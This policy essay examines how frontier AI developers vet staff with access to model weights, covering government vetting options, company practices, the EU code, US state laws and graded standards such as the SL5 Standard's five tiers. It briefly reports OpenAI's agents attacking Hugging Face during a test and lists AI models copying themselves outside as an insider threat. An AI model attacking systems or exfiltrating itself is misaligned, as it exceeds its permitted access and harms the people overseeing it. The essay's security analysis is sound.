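The main danger of government vetting is political. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* describes how the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two contractual limits on how the military could use its model. Under NSPM-11, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. A company that asks for vetting help may thus be giving its employees' personal details to a department that is also its customer and, at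 times, its opponent. An official could warn the company against employing a researcher who had criticised the government, and she might never learn why she lost the job.

Defenders can reply that a company is free to refuse, and that officials need not take part in the decision. This could work as it does in the nuclear model, where the government searches its records, passes on what it finds, and leaves the company to decide. But refusing may still have consequences. Crowell & Moring raise this concern about another part of the memorandum, a reserve of private AI experts for government use, asking whether taking part might become an informal expectation of doing business.

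A company could address some of these problems by insisting on written limits, under which officials disclose only specified kinds of information and the employee can see and contest anything unclassified. The gap in coverage is harder to fix, because foreign intelligence services can concentrate on the developers that did not sign up for vetting.

Voluntary help with vetting could be a clear gain for foreign employees at American AI companies. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that administration officials had earlier suggested barring them from frontier models. It argues that the vetting in NSPM-11 would give companies a way to keep them. An Indian or Canadian researcher who cannot get a clearance might well prefer an intrusive check to a ban.

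### A statutory scheme

A law could require every developer of sufficiently powerful models to vet the staff who can copy or alter them. It could give those developers access to FBI criminal records, as existing law does for nuclear plants. It could specify the grounds for refusal in advance, which would make it harder for officials to use vetting for retaliation.

The time needed to pass and implement such a law varies. Congress passed the pathogen law about eight months after the anthrax letters, and laboratories were working under it by the end of 2003. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which was not responding to a similar shock, proposed its access rule in 1984 and finished it in 1991. Seven years would be far too long for AI, but companies could start the same checks voluntarily, as far as employment law allows, while Congress worked out the details.

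Developers may also fear losing researchers. The best evidence on this comes from the pathogen law. A 2010 study by Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined published research on anthrax and Ebola. The number of scientists publishing on them grew after 2002. But scientists left the field at a higher rate than those studying a bacterium the law did not cover, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much research funding as before.

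Vetting probably explains only a little of that increase. The same laws imposed costly physical security and record-keeping, and the government greatly increased biodefence funding at the time, which would have raised spending per paper anyway. AI researchers have more alternative employers than anthrax researchers did, including companies abroad. Still, a short, predictable check of people with access to model weights is unlikely to drive many of them away, though annual psychological interviews for every researcher might.

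The law's requirements matter more than its existence. A copy of the original pathogen scheme would be quick, cheap and fair, but both Ding and Ivins would have passed it. The nuclear rule requires more of the employer and also covers the period after hiring, when most known insiders became threats.

### Full clearance

The best-known case for clearances is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that only the government has the authority and experience to protect AI secrets from a determined state. He wanted extreme vetting and clearances, regular integrity tests for employees, and secure government-style facilities where all research staff would work. He accepted that staff would have much less freedom to leave.

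He answered the complaint that this would slow American companies by arguing that each company is looking only at its own position. A company that becomes 10% slower may lose to its rivals, but if they all slow down together, the country keeps most of its lead. He wrote that keeping 90% of the pace is better than letting China steal everything and losing the whole advantage. He added that companies would suffer more if they waited and had to adopt the measures in a hurry.

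The point about rivals is good and supports any rule that applies to every company. But the 10% is only an illustration, and losing non-citizen researchers and waiting for clearances could easily slow a company by more than that. Theft would not reduce the American advantage to zero, because a stolen training method is of little use without the means to apply it.

Aschenbrenner makes a more practical suggestion elsewhere in the same essay. He guesses that only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one algorithmic breakthrough, and that the company could vet and monitor them intensively. The government could feasibly clear that many people if it had classified work for them. Clearing only this group would leave everyone else with access to the weights unvetted, so it could only supplement a broader scheme.

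A law on the nuclear model looks like the best of the three options for most staff. It admits non-citizens, gives companies government records they cannot get on their own, and leaves the decision with an employer who knows the work. But it would need a stronger appeals process. Nuclear operators share access records, so a refusal at one plant can count against a worker at the next. If the handful of frontier developers did the same, one company's mistake could shut a researcher out of her field, so she should be able to appeal to someone outside that company.

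## What AI developers do to screen staff, and what the law asks of them

No American law requires AI developers to vet their staff as nuclear operators must, so each company decides for itself. The companies publish much more about who can access model weights than about how they choose those people. Of the main rules that now apply to AI developers, only the EU's code of practice mentions background checks.

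### Anthropic

In October 2024 Anthropic published detailed security plans, which remain on the page where it records changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). It called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place. Under the plans, nobody would keep permanent high-level access to the weights. An employee who needed the weights would give a reason, confirm the request on a hardware device, get a colleague's approval and receive temporary access with as few permissions as possible. Most researchers would use tools that never expose the weights directly.

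The plans also included several internal "clearance levels", which have no official standing, and a programme to encourage staff to report insider risks. Anthropic would plant decoy files that look like model weights and alert security staff if anyone tried to open one. The company would also sweep its offices regularly for hidden surveillance devices. OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room during a routine check of that kind.

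Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic later limited outbound network traffic to prevent anyone from stealing a complete set of weights. If the weights took up two terabytes and total outbound traffic were limited to ten megabytes a second, a thief would need more than two days to copy them, and security staff would have that long to notice.

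How Anthropic screens new staff is much less clear. Its May 2025 policy listed SOC 2, a common security audit, among the standards the company would follow. Companies often satisfy SOC 2 auditors partly by showing that they run background checks, so Anthropic probably runs at least basic ones. But this is little evidence of how thorough those checks are, or of whether people with access to the weights undergo further checks.

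### Which insiders ASL-3 covered

Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The security protections required the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force put "internal employees" in scope, along with criminal groups, terrorists and corporate espionage teams. But a footnote limited this to "basic" insiders, meaning people with no access to the systems that process model weights. It excluded "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders whom a state has compromised.

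Sophistication here depends on access, not skill. Karl, the invented administrator, would have counted as sophisticated on his first day if he could log in to the machines that ran the model, while a gifted hacker in the sales department without that access would have counted as basic. ASL-3 therefore covered employees who would have to break in, but not those who already had access. It is easily confused with RAND's SL3, which does cover an insider with real access.

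Anthropic adopted this wording on 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the new protections. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the change a minor revision, which is hard to accept because a disgruntled engineer with access to the weights had apparently been in scope the day before. The new wording may have been a more honest account of what the company could defend against, but it would have been better for Anthropic to say so.

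Another dispute concerns employees of other companies. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the term "corporate espionage teams" must cover any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies also provide computing to Anthropic, so some of their employees have physical access to machines that process its model weights.

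If everyone with access to those machines is a sophisticated insider, many people whom Anthropic does not employ were outside the scope of ASL-3, which few readers of the policy would have guessed. If the term covers only people with authorised access to the weights themselves, ASL-3 required Anthropic to be highly protected against data-centre technicians and their managers.

The cloud companies do have defences. Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that none of its own staff, however senior, can log in and read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group found no gaps in the design. This is much weaker evidence of protection against a team that has tools, time with the servers and a manager willing to ignore what it does, because makers of AI chips do not design them to resist physical attack. The critics are right that the wording of Anthropic's commitment was ambiguous. Outsiders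 cannot see how well Anthropic had checked its suppliers' controls, so they cannot tell whether it broke that commitment.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version effective from July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It also sets the goal of an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic would log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying conduct by people or AI systems. Such a system might well have caught Karl copying configuration files. It would also record a researcher gathering evidence of a safety problem, which makes the policy's anonymous reporting channel and its promise to protect people who use it more important.

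The same document goes much further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It says that once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access should get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls should apply to everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". This would close the gap in the ASL-3 footnote, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

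### OpenAI

OpenAI said in a June 2024 post on its research infrastructure that more than one person must approve access to storage holding research model weights. Its job advertisements mention background checks, which it runs as local law allows. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* quotes a company statement that refers to "insider-risk programs", but the quoted passage does not describe them.

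Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarises a July 2025 *Financial Times* report on a security crackdown at the company. OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners in its offices and strengthened physical security at its data centres. Under a practice it called "information tenting", it cut the number of employees who could know about sensitive projects and limited where they could discuss them. Its computers could connect to the outside internet only with approval. Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer, allegedly got into the executive conference room in September 2026 despite these measures.

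A Reuters investigation published in November 2026 and carried by The Indian Express described a longer history of complaints. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had warned OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Their main complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it easily. Three people also said that researchers often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing models, without anyone checking the changes for security flaws.

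In 2023 an outsider broke into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, afterwards shared a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" with some board members. OpenAI said the intruder had reached only message channels that were open to the whole company.

In reply, OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security. It said that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository does not contain model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly.

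Reuters did not name its sources, and former employees may have grievances, but one part of their account has outside support. The security firm Hacktron AI said that in July 2026 three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there reached the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them. The company and its critics could both be right, because OpenAI could guard its weights well but leave training methods where too many employees can read them, which would still be a serious weakness.

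OpenAI began tightening security in August, after its own AI agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test. One of Reuters' sources said an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) lists weight protection, encryption and expanded monitoring among the new controls on OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI said it had also more strictly isolated programs that run model-written code, so that one compromised program could not reach the internet by itself.

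On 2 November OpenAI announced another round of security work, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). Its partner in the work is Cathedral Systems, a start-up that had said days earlier that it had hacked Anthropic and reached internal discussions of sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included business contacts and basic account records. OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report flaws, to a maximum of $172,000, according to its announcement in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

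Nearly all of this concerns machines and code. Better isolation limits what a disloyal employee can reach but does not help OpenAI decide whom to trust.

OpenAI has also fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*. Outsiders cannot tell from such an allegation whether a company has stopped a leak or removed critics. Other researchers may conclude that criticism is risky and keep quiet.

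### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies and finds that protecting model weights is a common element. The frameworks mostly set security targets. The descriptions below come from the versions published in 2025.

Google DeepMind bases its security targets on RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. SL2 does not cover insiders, so a developer could meet the first target without any protection against them. Google as a whole is more open about its hiring checks than most developers. Its cloud-security documentation says that it verifies education and past employment and checks references, and that it may also run criminal, credit, immigration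 and security checks where the law permits, depending on the job. Linwei Ding presumably went through some version of these checks when Google hired him in 2019.

Microsoft's framework includes insiders among the threats that its security for high-risk models should stop. It would limit access to the weights of its most capable models mainly to core research, safety and security teams. Microsoft also says that it repeats background checks every two years for cloud staff who need access to customer data or production systems. Few statements by these companies come as close to describing vetting for a specific role. The checks also matter to other developers, because Microsoft's data centres run their models too.

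Meta's framework would restrict a high-risk model to a core research team and a more dangerous one to a small number of experts. Those limits reduce the number of people Meta has to trust, but do not specify how it would choose them. xAI's target is to prevent theft by a "motivated non-state actor", so the company could meet it and still lose its model weights to an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

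### What the rules require

| Rule | Legal force | Staff vetting | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | Names background checks; allows alternatives | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Leaves it to the developer | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Leaves it to the developer | A new state office and the attorney general |
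| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon, which can bind suppliers by contract | Leaves it to the Pentagon | The Pentagon |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Leaves it open, as reported | An outside auditor |

### The EU code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. These companies can show that they comply by following the code of practice, though the European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter is relevant to only a small number of them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

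The chapter's English text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, defines insider threats to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, infiltrators, accidental leaks and AI models that copy themselves to outside systems. Signatories should carry out "background checks on employees and contractors" who "have or might reasonably obtain read or write access" to unreleased weights, or to the systems that control access to them. The checks would cover researchers, Karl and many of a cloud supplier's administrators, but not a cleaner or a salesperson.

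The code does not define a background check, so a company could arguably satisfy it with a criminal-record search and a call to a former employer. The stated purpose is to stop hostile people from getting a job with access. Other measures in the code may do more good, because they also apply after hiring. Signatories should:

- limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through a protected interface
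- review everyone's authorisation at least every six months
- train staff to recognise and report insider threats
- check training data for signs of tampering
- inspect data centres and other sensitive workplaces for unauthorised people and devices
- carry out "periodic personnel integrity testing"

The code does not specify what integrity testing involves. It might mean offering staff a fake bribe, or merely checking whether they follow the access rules. The list omits a rule that two people must approve access, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both say they have one.

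A signatory can replace any of the listed measures with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in a report to the AI Office. The signatory normally submits this report by the time it puts the model on the market. The duties do not apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can already download, and they end when the signatory publishes the model's weights.

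The AI Office therefore sees a company's own description of its checks. The code calls for regular outside security reviews only if the company lacks the expertise to do its own, and an inadequate security team may not recognise its own shortcomings.

### State laws

Most duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording covers sabotage as well as theft, and "internal" plainly includes employees. But the law does not specify which security practices developers must adopt.

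The developer must then follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company whose framework promises to vet everyone with access to the weights therefore takes a legal risk that a competitor with a vaguer framework avoids. Anthropic says its framework under the law covers how it protects model weights.

SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers and requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. However, the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. If an engineer sold a model to a foreign government, the company might have nothing to report to California. The EU code is much stricter, requiring signatories to report a serious breach involving stolen weights within five days.

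New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections". The phrase does not mention staff screening, though administrative protections could include it. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law much closer to California's. The amended law relies on published safety frameworks, gives companies 72 hours to report incidents and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. A developer can probably comply without running any particular background check. Illinois has gone further on enforcement by requiring an annual outside audit of security safeguards, according to CPO Magazine.

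### Defence contractors and the White House accord

The defence authorisation act that President Trump signed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys. The framework has to address workforce risks, including insider threats, as well as theft and tampering. It can apply to companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon, and the act directs officials to build on existing contractor rules where they can. Whether a supplier has to vet its engineers depends on what the Pentagon writes into its contracts.

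Existing rules require defence contractors to screen people before giving them access to systems that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. These rules do not cover a supplier's commercial model weights unless the weights share a system with that information. The new framework could be an improvement if the Pentagon applied the same requirement to the weights, but it would still not cover developers that do not sell to the Pentagon.

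The White House accord is broader, but weaker because it is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Staff vetting could count as an internal control, and an auditor who asked how a company chooses the people who can copy its weights would learn more than the public can from any of the frameworks. But the auditor would need a standard for judging the answer, and the reported terms do not set one.

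## Graded vetting standards proposed for AI staff

Several recent proposals set standards that an auditor could use to judge how an AI developer vets its staff. They all hold that people who could do more harm with their access should face stricter checks. An engineer who can copy a frontier model's weights would face interviews and close monitoring, while someone who books travel for the sales team would need little more than an ordinary employment check.

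In-depth checks are slow and intrusive, and because hostile insiders are rare, most of the people they flag will be innocent. A company that limits these checks to a small group will wrongly suspect fewer people and have time to investigate each case. It should choose the group by access, not seniority, since a data-centre technician may be able to do more damage than a vice-president.

A spy can also learn from the grading where the checks are weakest. He can apply for a job in a lower tier and work towards the model weights from there, through a transfer or a borrowed login. The company therefore has to enforce the boundaries between tiers as well as vet the people within them.

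### RAND's levels for weights and for training methods

RAND's 2024 scale of security levels for protecting model weights first includes insider threats at Security Level 3 (SL3), where the measures include interfaces that make the weights harder to copy. At SL4 and SL5, an insider may be working for a state that has provided training and a convincing false history that an ordinary background check is unlikely to expose.

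RAND's general advice on staff was to authorise fewer people to access the weights and to set up insider-threat programmes. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and only two specialists in insider threats. It also covered only measures developers can take themselves, so it left out government records, which private vetting most lacks.

In RAND's 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting training methods, which they call algorithmic insights. These levels add to whatever protection the weights already have. A developer can aim for different levels for each, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its methods if it thinks thieves would rather have the weights.

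ISL1 and ISL2 consist mostly of good practice that many developers may already follow. From ISL2 upwards, the company divides up its knowledge more strictly at each level, so that fewer people understand a whole method. ISL3 adds a formal insider-threat programme and a system for classifying data by sensitivity. ISL4 and ISL5 can involve vetting to government standards, isolated sites shielded against electronic eavesdropping, and limits on researchers' travel and communications.

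These levels restrict people so heavily because a method can leak in conversation. The experts RAND consulted thought attacks through people were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Many leaks in conversation involve no disloyalty. A researcher may say too much in a conference talk, or over dinner with a friend from another company. Vetting would do little to prevent this, because a loyal person with a clean record can still be indiscreet. Training would help more, as would a need-to-know rule that limited what the researcher knew.

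Travel limits are harder to justify. They protect researchers from being approached or threatened abroad, but an employee who has already decided to pass on a method can do so by phone. They would also be a heavy burden on staff with family overseas, and people with ordinary security clearances generally have to report foreign travel rather than give it up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security and productivity to conflict more for methods than for weights, and leave each developer to decide whether the higher levels are worth it. ISL3 seems reasonable for any frontier developer. Travel limits would make sense, if at all, only for the few people who know the most valuable methods in full.

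### The five tiers of the SL5 Standard

The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026 and published in May, contains the most detailed scheme for staff. Under it, a developer assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on the position's access to protected models and security-critical infrastructure. The developer reviews these levels every year and whenever a job changes significantly. The standard leaves the exact boundaries of the middle levels to a companion document.

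| Tier | Access | Checks | Monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company systems | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Set in the companion document | Deeper than SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Set in the companion document | Deeper than SenL-2 | Closer than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
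| SenL-4 | Secure areas only with an escort | Adds interviews with the person and referees | Closer than SenL-3 | Also gives notice of travel and accepts the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Custody of weights; secure areas without an escort | Interviews, as for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Also follows custodians' procedures and accepts restrictions after leaving |

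The developer would rescreen staff every 18 months at SenL-1, with the interval shortening to 13 months at SenL-5. It would also rescreen anyone who moves to a higher tier or whose conduct triggers an alert. The intervals vary surprisingly little between tiers: the developer would screen a custodian of the weights only about 38% more often than a receptionist. It would screen the receptionist twice as often as American rules require for a nuclear reactor operator.

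The disclosure form departs even further from the principle of grading, because Thiergart and colleagues require it at every tier. They call it a "Private SF-86", after the government's long questionnaire for clearances. The developer would check the answers against sources a private employer may lawfully use. If the form asked about debts, drug use and foreign relatives, as the original does, the receptionist would have to disclose as much as the custodian. A short form for the lower tiers would fit the principle better.

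The standard's access controls are stricter than its vetting and are designed on the assumption that vetting will sometimes fail. Systems with direct access to the weights sit in separate "weight enclaves", where nobody can write or run code interactively. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. Two people must authorise any operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold SenL-5. Thiergart and colleagues justify this rule partly on the grounds that private vetting is weak against capable states. They also reprint federal guidance that organisations consider rotating the people who share this duty, which would make collusion harder.

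Suppliers' engineers get sensitivity levels too. New staff can have provisional access while the developer vets them, with extra safeguards.

### Government partnership or private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. The standard's personnel rules offer two options, described in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* (updated June 2026). In a formal partnership, the government would use its existing powers to investigate staff and decide whether to approve them. This would give the strongest assurance, but the government would have to agree and might need a new law. Otherwise, developers could run the five tiers themselves, though information from the government would help them greatly.

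Companies lack access to intelligence files, and there are other good reasons to doubt private vetting. Lying on the government's form is a federal crime, whereas a person who lies to an employer usually risks losing only the job. A state that spends years preparing a candidate can also supply a genuine degree, real former employers and sincere referees.

Government vetting has also failed. Ames, Manning and Snowden all held clearances. Most known insiders turned after they were hired, and an employer that sees its staff every day may notice a change before officials do. Private vetting could therefore be nearly as good as the government's at spotting people who turn later. It would be much worse at catching planted candidates, who matter most at SL5.

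The draft suggests three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, a new statute or an arrangement to share information. Classified contracts would leave out most of the staff, and a statute might take years. Sharing information looks the most promising for now, because the company could do the rest of the vetting itself. This would address the worst weakness of private vetting, though it would not prove that private vetting is sufficient.

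The partnership also has a timing problem. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force says it aims for American developers to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A contractor's employee takes about eight months to get a Top Secret clearance, so a developer that started clearing people only after the decision would miss that target. But it could not easily start earlier without classified work to justify the clearances.

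### The Institute for Progress proposal

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, Nevo argues that the government should design the screening. The essay proposes a national programme to develop ways of reaching SL5, so that they are ready if the country needs them.

Under the proposal, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies defend their networks, would work with DCSA on screening AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The screening would have to balance security against the need to hire quickly. Nevo accepts that the screening might require exceptions to employment law and cites the rules for nuclear plants as a precedent. Officials would also help developers protect every route to the weights, including those insiders use, against copying or changes by anyone acting alone.

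He argues for government involvement on economic grounds. A developer bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or corrupts its model, and if it spends heavily on security it may fall behind rivals that don't. The argument applies well to vetting, because a company that loses a good researcher to a competitor with quicker hiring bears the whole loss immediately, while most of the benefit of careful vetting is invisible and goes to others.

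Nevo also treats staff as possible victims, since a foreign service may threaten an engineer or her family. He wants clear procedures for staff to report threats to the government, and suggests that people who could single-handedly undermine a critical system may one day need special protection. This addition is valuable because an employee who fears losing her access if she reports an approach may keep quiet.

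Government teams would also attack important AI systems every quarter, sometimes using an insider's credentials. These exercises would show developers what a disloyal employee could do if vetting failed, long before anyone knew whether the vetting worked. The essay covers fairness in much less detail and does not settle who would decide whether an employee passes, on what grounds, or how she could appeal.

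### Sorting 3,000 people

An invented developer has 3,000 staff. At first, 300 of them can move raw weights, because the company gives full read access to every cluster administrator and to most researchers who run its models. It then builds a protected interface that lets people use the weights without copying them, and 260 of the 300 lose their raw access. Of those 260, 100 can still change training runs and are reassigned to SenL-4, while the other 160 only run experiments and are reassigned to SenL-3. The hours in the table are a guess at the work needed to vet one new person.

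| Tier | Staff in the example | Hours each | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Sales, legal and office staff | 2 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
| SenL-2 | Product engineers with no need for training code | 4 | 700 | 700 |
| SenL-3 | Researchers who read training code or use the protected interface | 10 | 500 | 660 |
| SenL-4 | Staff who can change training runs, permissions or logs | 30 | 200 | 300 |
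| SenL-5 | Staff who can move raw weights | 60 | 300 | 40 |
| Total hours | | | 34,400 | 23,400 |

Vetting all 3,000 people to the standard for custodians would take 180,000 hours, so grading alone cuts the work by about four-fifths. The protected interface cuts the remaining work by nearly a third. It also reduces the number of people who need interviews from 500 to 340, because 160 of the 260 people who moved down dropped two tiers. If all 260 had stopped at SenL-4, the company would still have had to interview 500 people.

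The interface reduces the risk of theft even more than it reduces the workload. Suppose one employee in 1,000 is hostile. Without vetting, a group of 300 people with raw access has about a 26% chance of including at least one hostile person, and a group of 40 has about a 4% chance. A screen that caught 80% of hostile people would lower the risk for the group of 300 to about 6%. Cutting the group to 40 therefore reduces the risk slightly more than screening all 300, and doing both brings it below 1%.

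A foreign service would presumably concentrate on the remaining 40. Each would have to become about seven and a half times as likely to be hostile to cancel the benefit, which could happen if the service knows their names. The company should keep the list private and take seriously Nevo's point about protecting key people. The calculation also covers only the theft of weights. The 100 engineers now in SenL-4 can still tamper with a model, and the researchers still know how the company trains it.

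The example shows that a company could be seriously short of the SenL-5 staff it needs to meet the SL5 Standard. The standard's protected network covers research as well as the weights, and all of it must be inside secure areas. Only people with SenL-5 can enter these areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. If all 960 people in SenL-3 and SenL-4 worked on the network, SenL-5 staff would have to escort them continuously. At one escort for every ten people, the company would need 96 escorts on duty at once, but it has only 40 people in SenL-5.

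It could promote more people to SenL-5, but that would undo much of the cut if they also gained custody of the weights. Separating permission to enter the research areas from custody of the weights would work better. The June text may be a step toward this, since it ties the vetting requirement to unescorted access to the weight enclaves, which far fewer people need to enter.

### Cost, hiring and shared code

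Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, although none of these proposals comes with a published estimate of what its vetting would cost a developer. At the price the government charges civilian agencies for a Top Secret investigation, vetting the 340 people in the top two tiers would cost about $2 million, a small sum compared with the pay of 340 AI engineers.

Rescreening is more wasteful, because at intervals of 13 to 18 months the developer would repeat between 2,000 and 2,800 checks a year, more than half of them on people in the two lowest tiers. Rescreening those tiers every three years would at least halve that part of the work, and investigators could spend the time on people who can access the model weights.

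Delay may be a larger problem. Private employers routinely bring in new staff within days or weeks, according to ClearanceJobs. A researcher with two good offers may not wait two months for one company to interview her old colleagues. The company can reduce this risk by letting her start in a lower tier and do useful work through the protected interface while the interviews continue. The problem would mostly disappear if every frontier developer had to run the same checks, though foreign competitors could still hire faster.

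Shared code can make the tiers meaningless. If the hypothetical developer kept most of its code in one repository, as Reuters' sources said OpenAI did, all 700 of its product engineers could read the training code. They would then belong in SenL-3 regardless of job title, and moving them there would add 4,200 hours of vetting. Even after vetting, 700 more people would be able to take a method elsewhere.

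Splitting the repository is the better answer, but engineers fix faults and reuse work more easily when they can see one another's code. A developer could start by separating the few projects that hold its most valuable methods. It should also base each person's vetting tier on their account permissions, not their job title.

Even perfect access records would not show everything staff know. The SL5 Standard assigns tiers mainly by access to models and infrastructure, so a researcher who invented the company's best training method but never handles the weights might be placed in a middle tier. RAND's levels for methods would account for that researcher's knowledge, and a developer would do well to grade each position under both systems and apply the stricter result.

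Experts do not seem to regard vetting as the most urgent task in AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. It calls for vetting adapted to AI, but vetting is not among the ten priorities they rated most important. Confidential computing, which protects weights while a chip is using them, came fourth, and tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights came eighth. This fits the invented example, in which taking away access did slightly more than screening. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and the paper discloses that several of its recommendations could benefit them.

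The proposals also come from a small group of experts, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. Nevo is an author of both RAND reports, the Institute for Progress essay and *AI Security Priorities*. RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 Standard both thank Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud.

No developer appears to have published results from using the five tiers. MATS, a research training programme in AI safety, reports that the team behind the SL5 Standard is building mock data centres with frontier developers. These could show whether escorts and two-person rules are workable, but not whether an interview would expose a trained infiltrator. Even a live trial might not show that.

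A developer could still learn a good deal by trying the tiers on one research team for a year. It could record how long the vetting took, how many recruits withdrew, how many alerts led to anything, and how often people borrowed access that their own tier did not allow.

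## Foreign nationals, export control and employment law

A developer that sorts its staff by level of access still has to decide how much nationality should count, and in American AI that decision affects a large part of the workforce. According to *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article on the national-security law site Just Security, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who studied abroad, so the share whom export law treats as foreign must be lower. AI companies do not publish their own figures.

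China is the largest source of foreign-trained researchers at the top of the field. The same article cites the Global AI Talent Tracker from MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy. The tracker found that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Where researchers studied is only a rough guide to their citizenship. The article also reports that 72% of AI researchers educated in China now work at American institutions. That figure probably describes a narrower group, because China itself employs too many AI researchers for it to be plausible for everyone educated there.

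### The deemed-export rule

US export law covers conversations as well as shipments. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign person in the next room, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. It calls this a deemed export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the text of the rule, which a company has to apply in roughly this order:

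1. Is the information "technology" or source code that the Commerce Department controls? Published material generally is not.
2. Would the company be releasing it? The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.
3. Is the recipient a foreign person?
4. Which country counts? The rule uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian.
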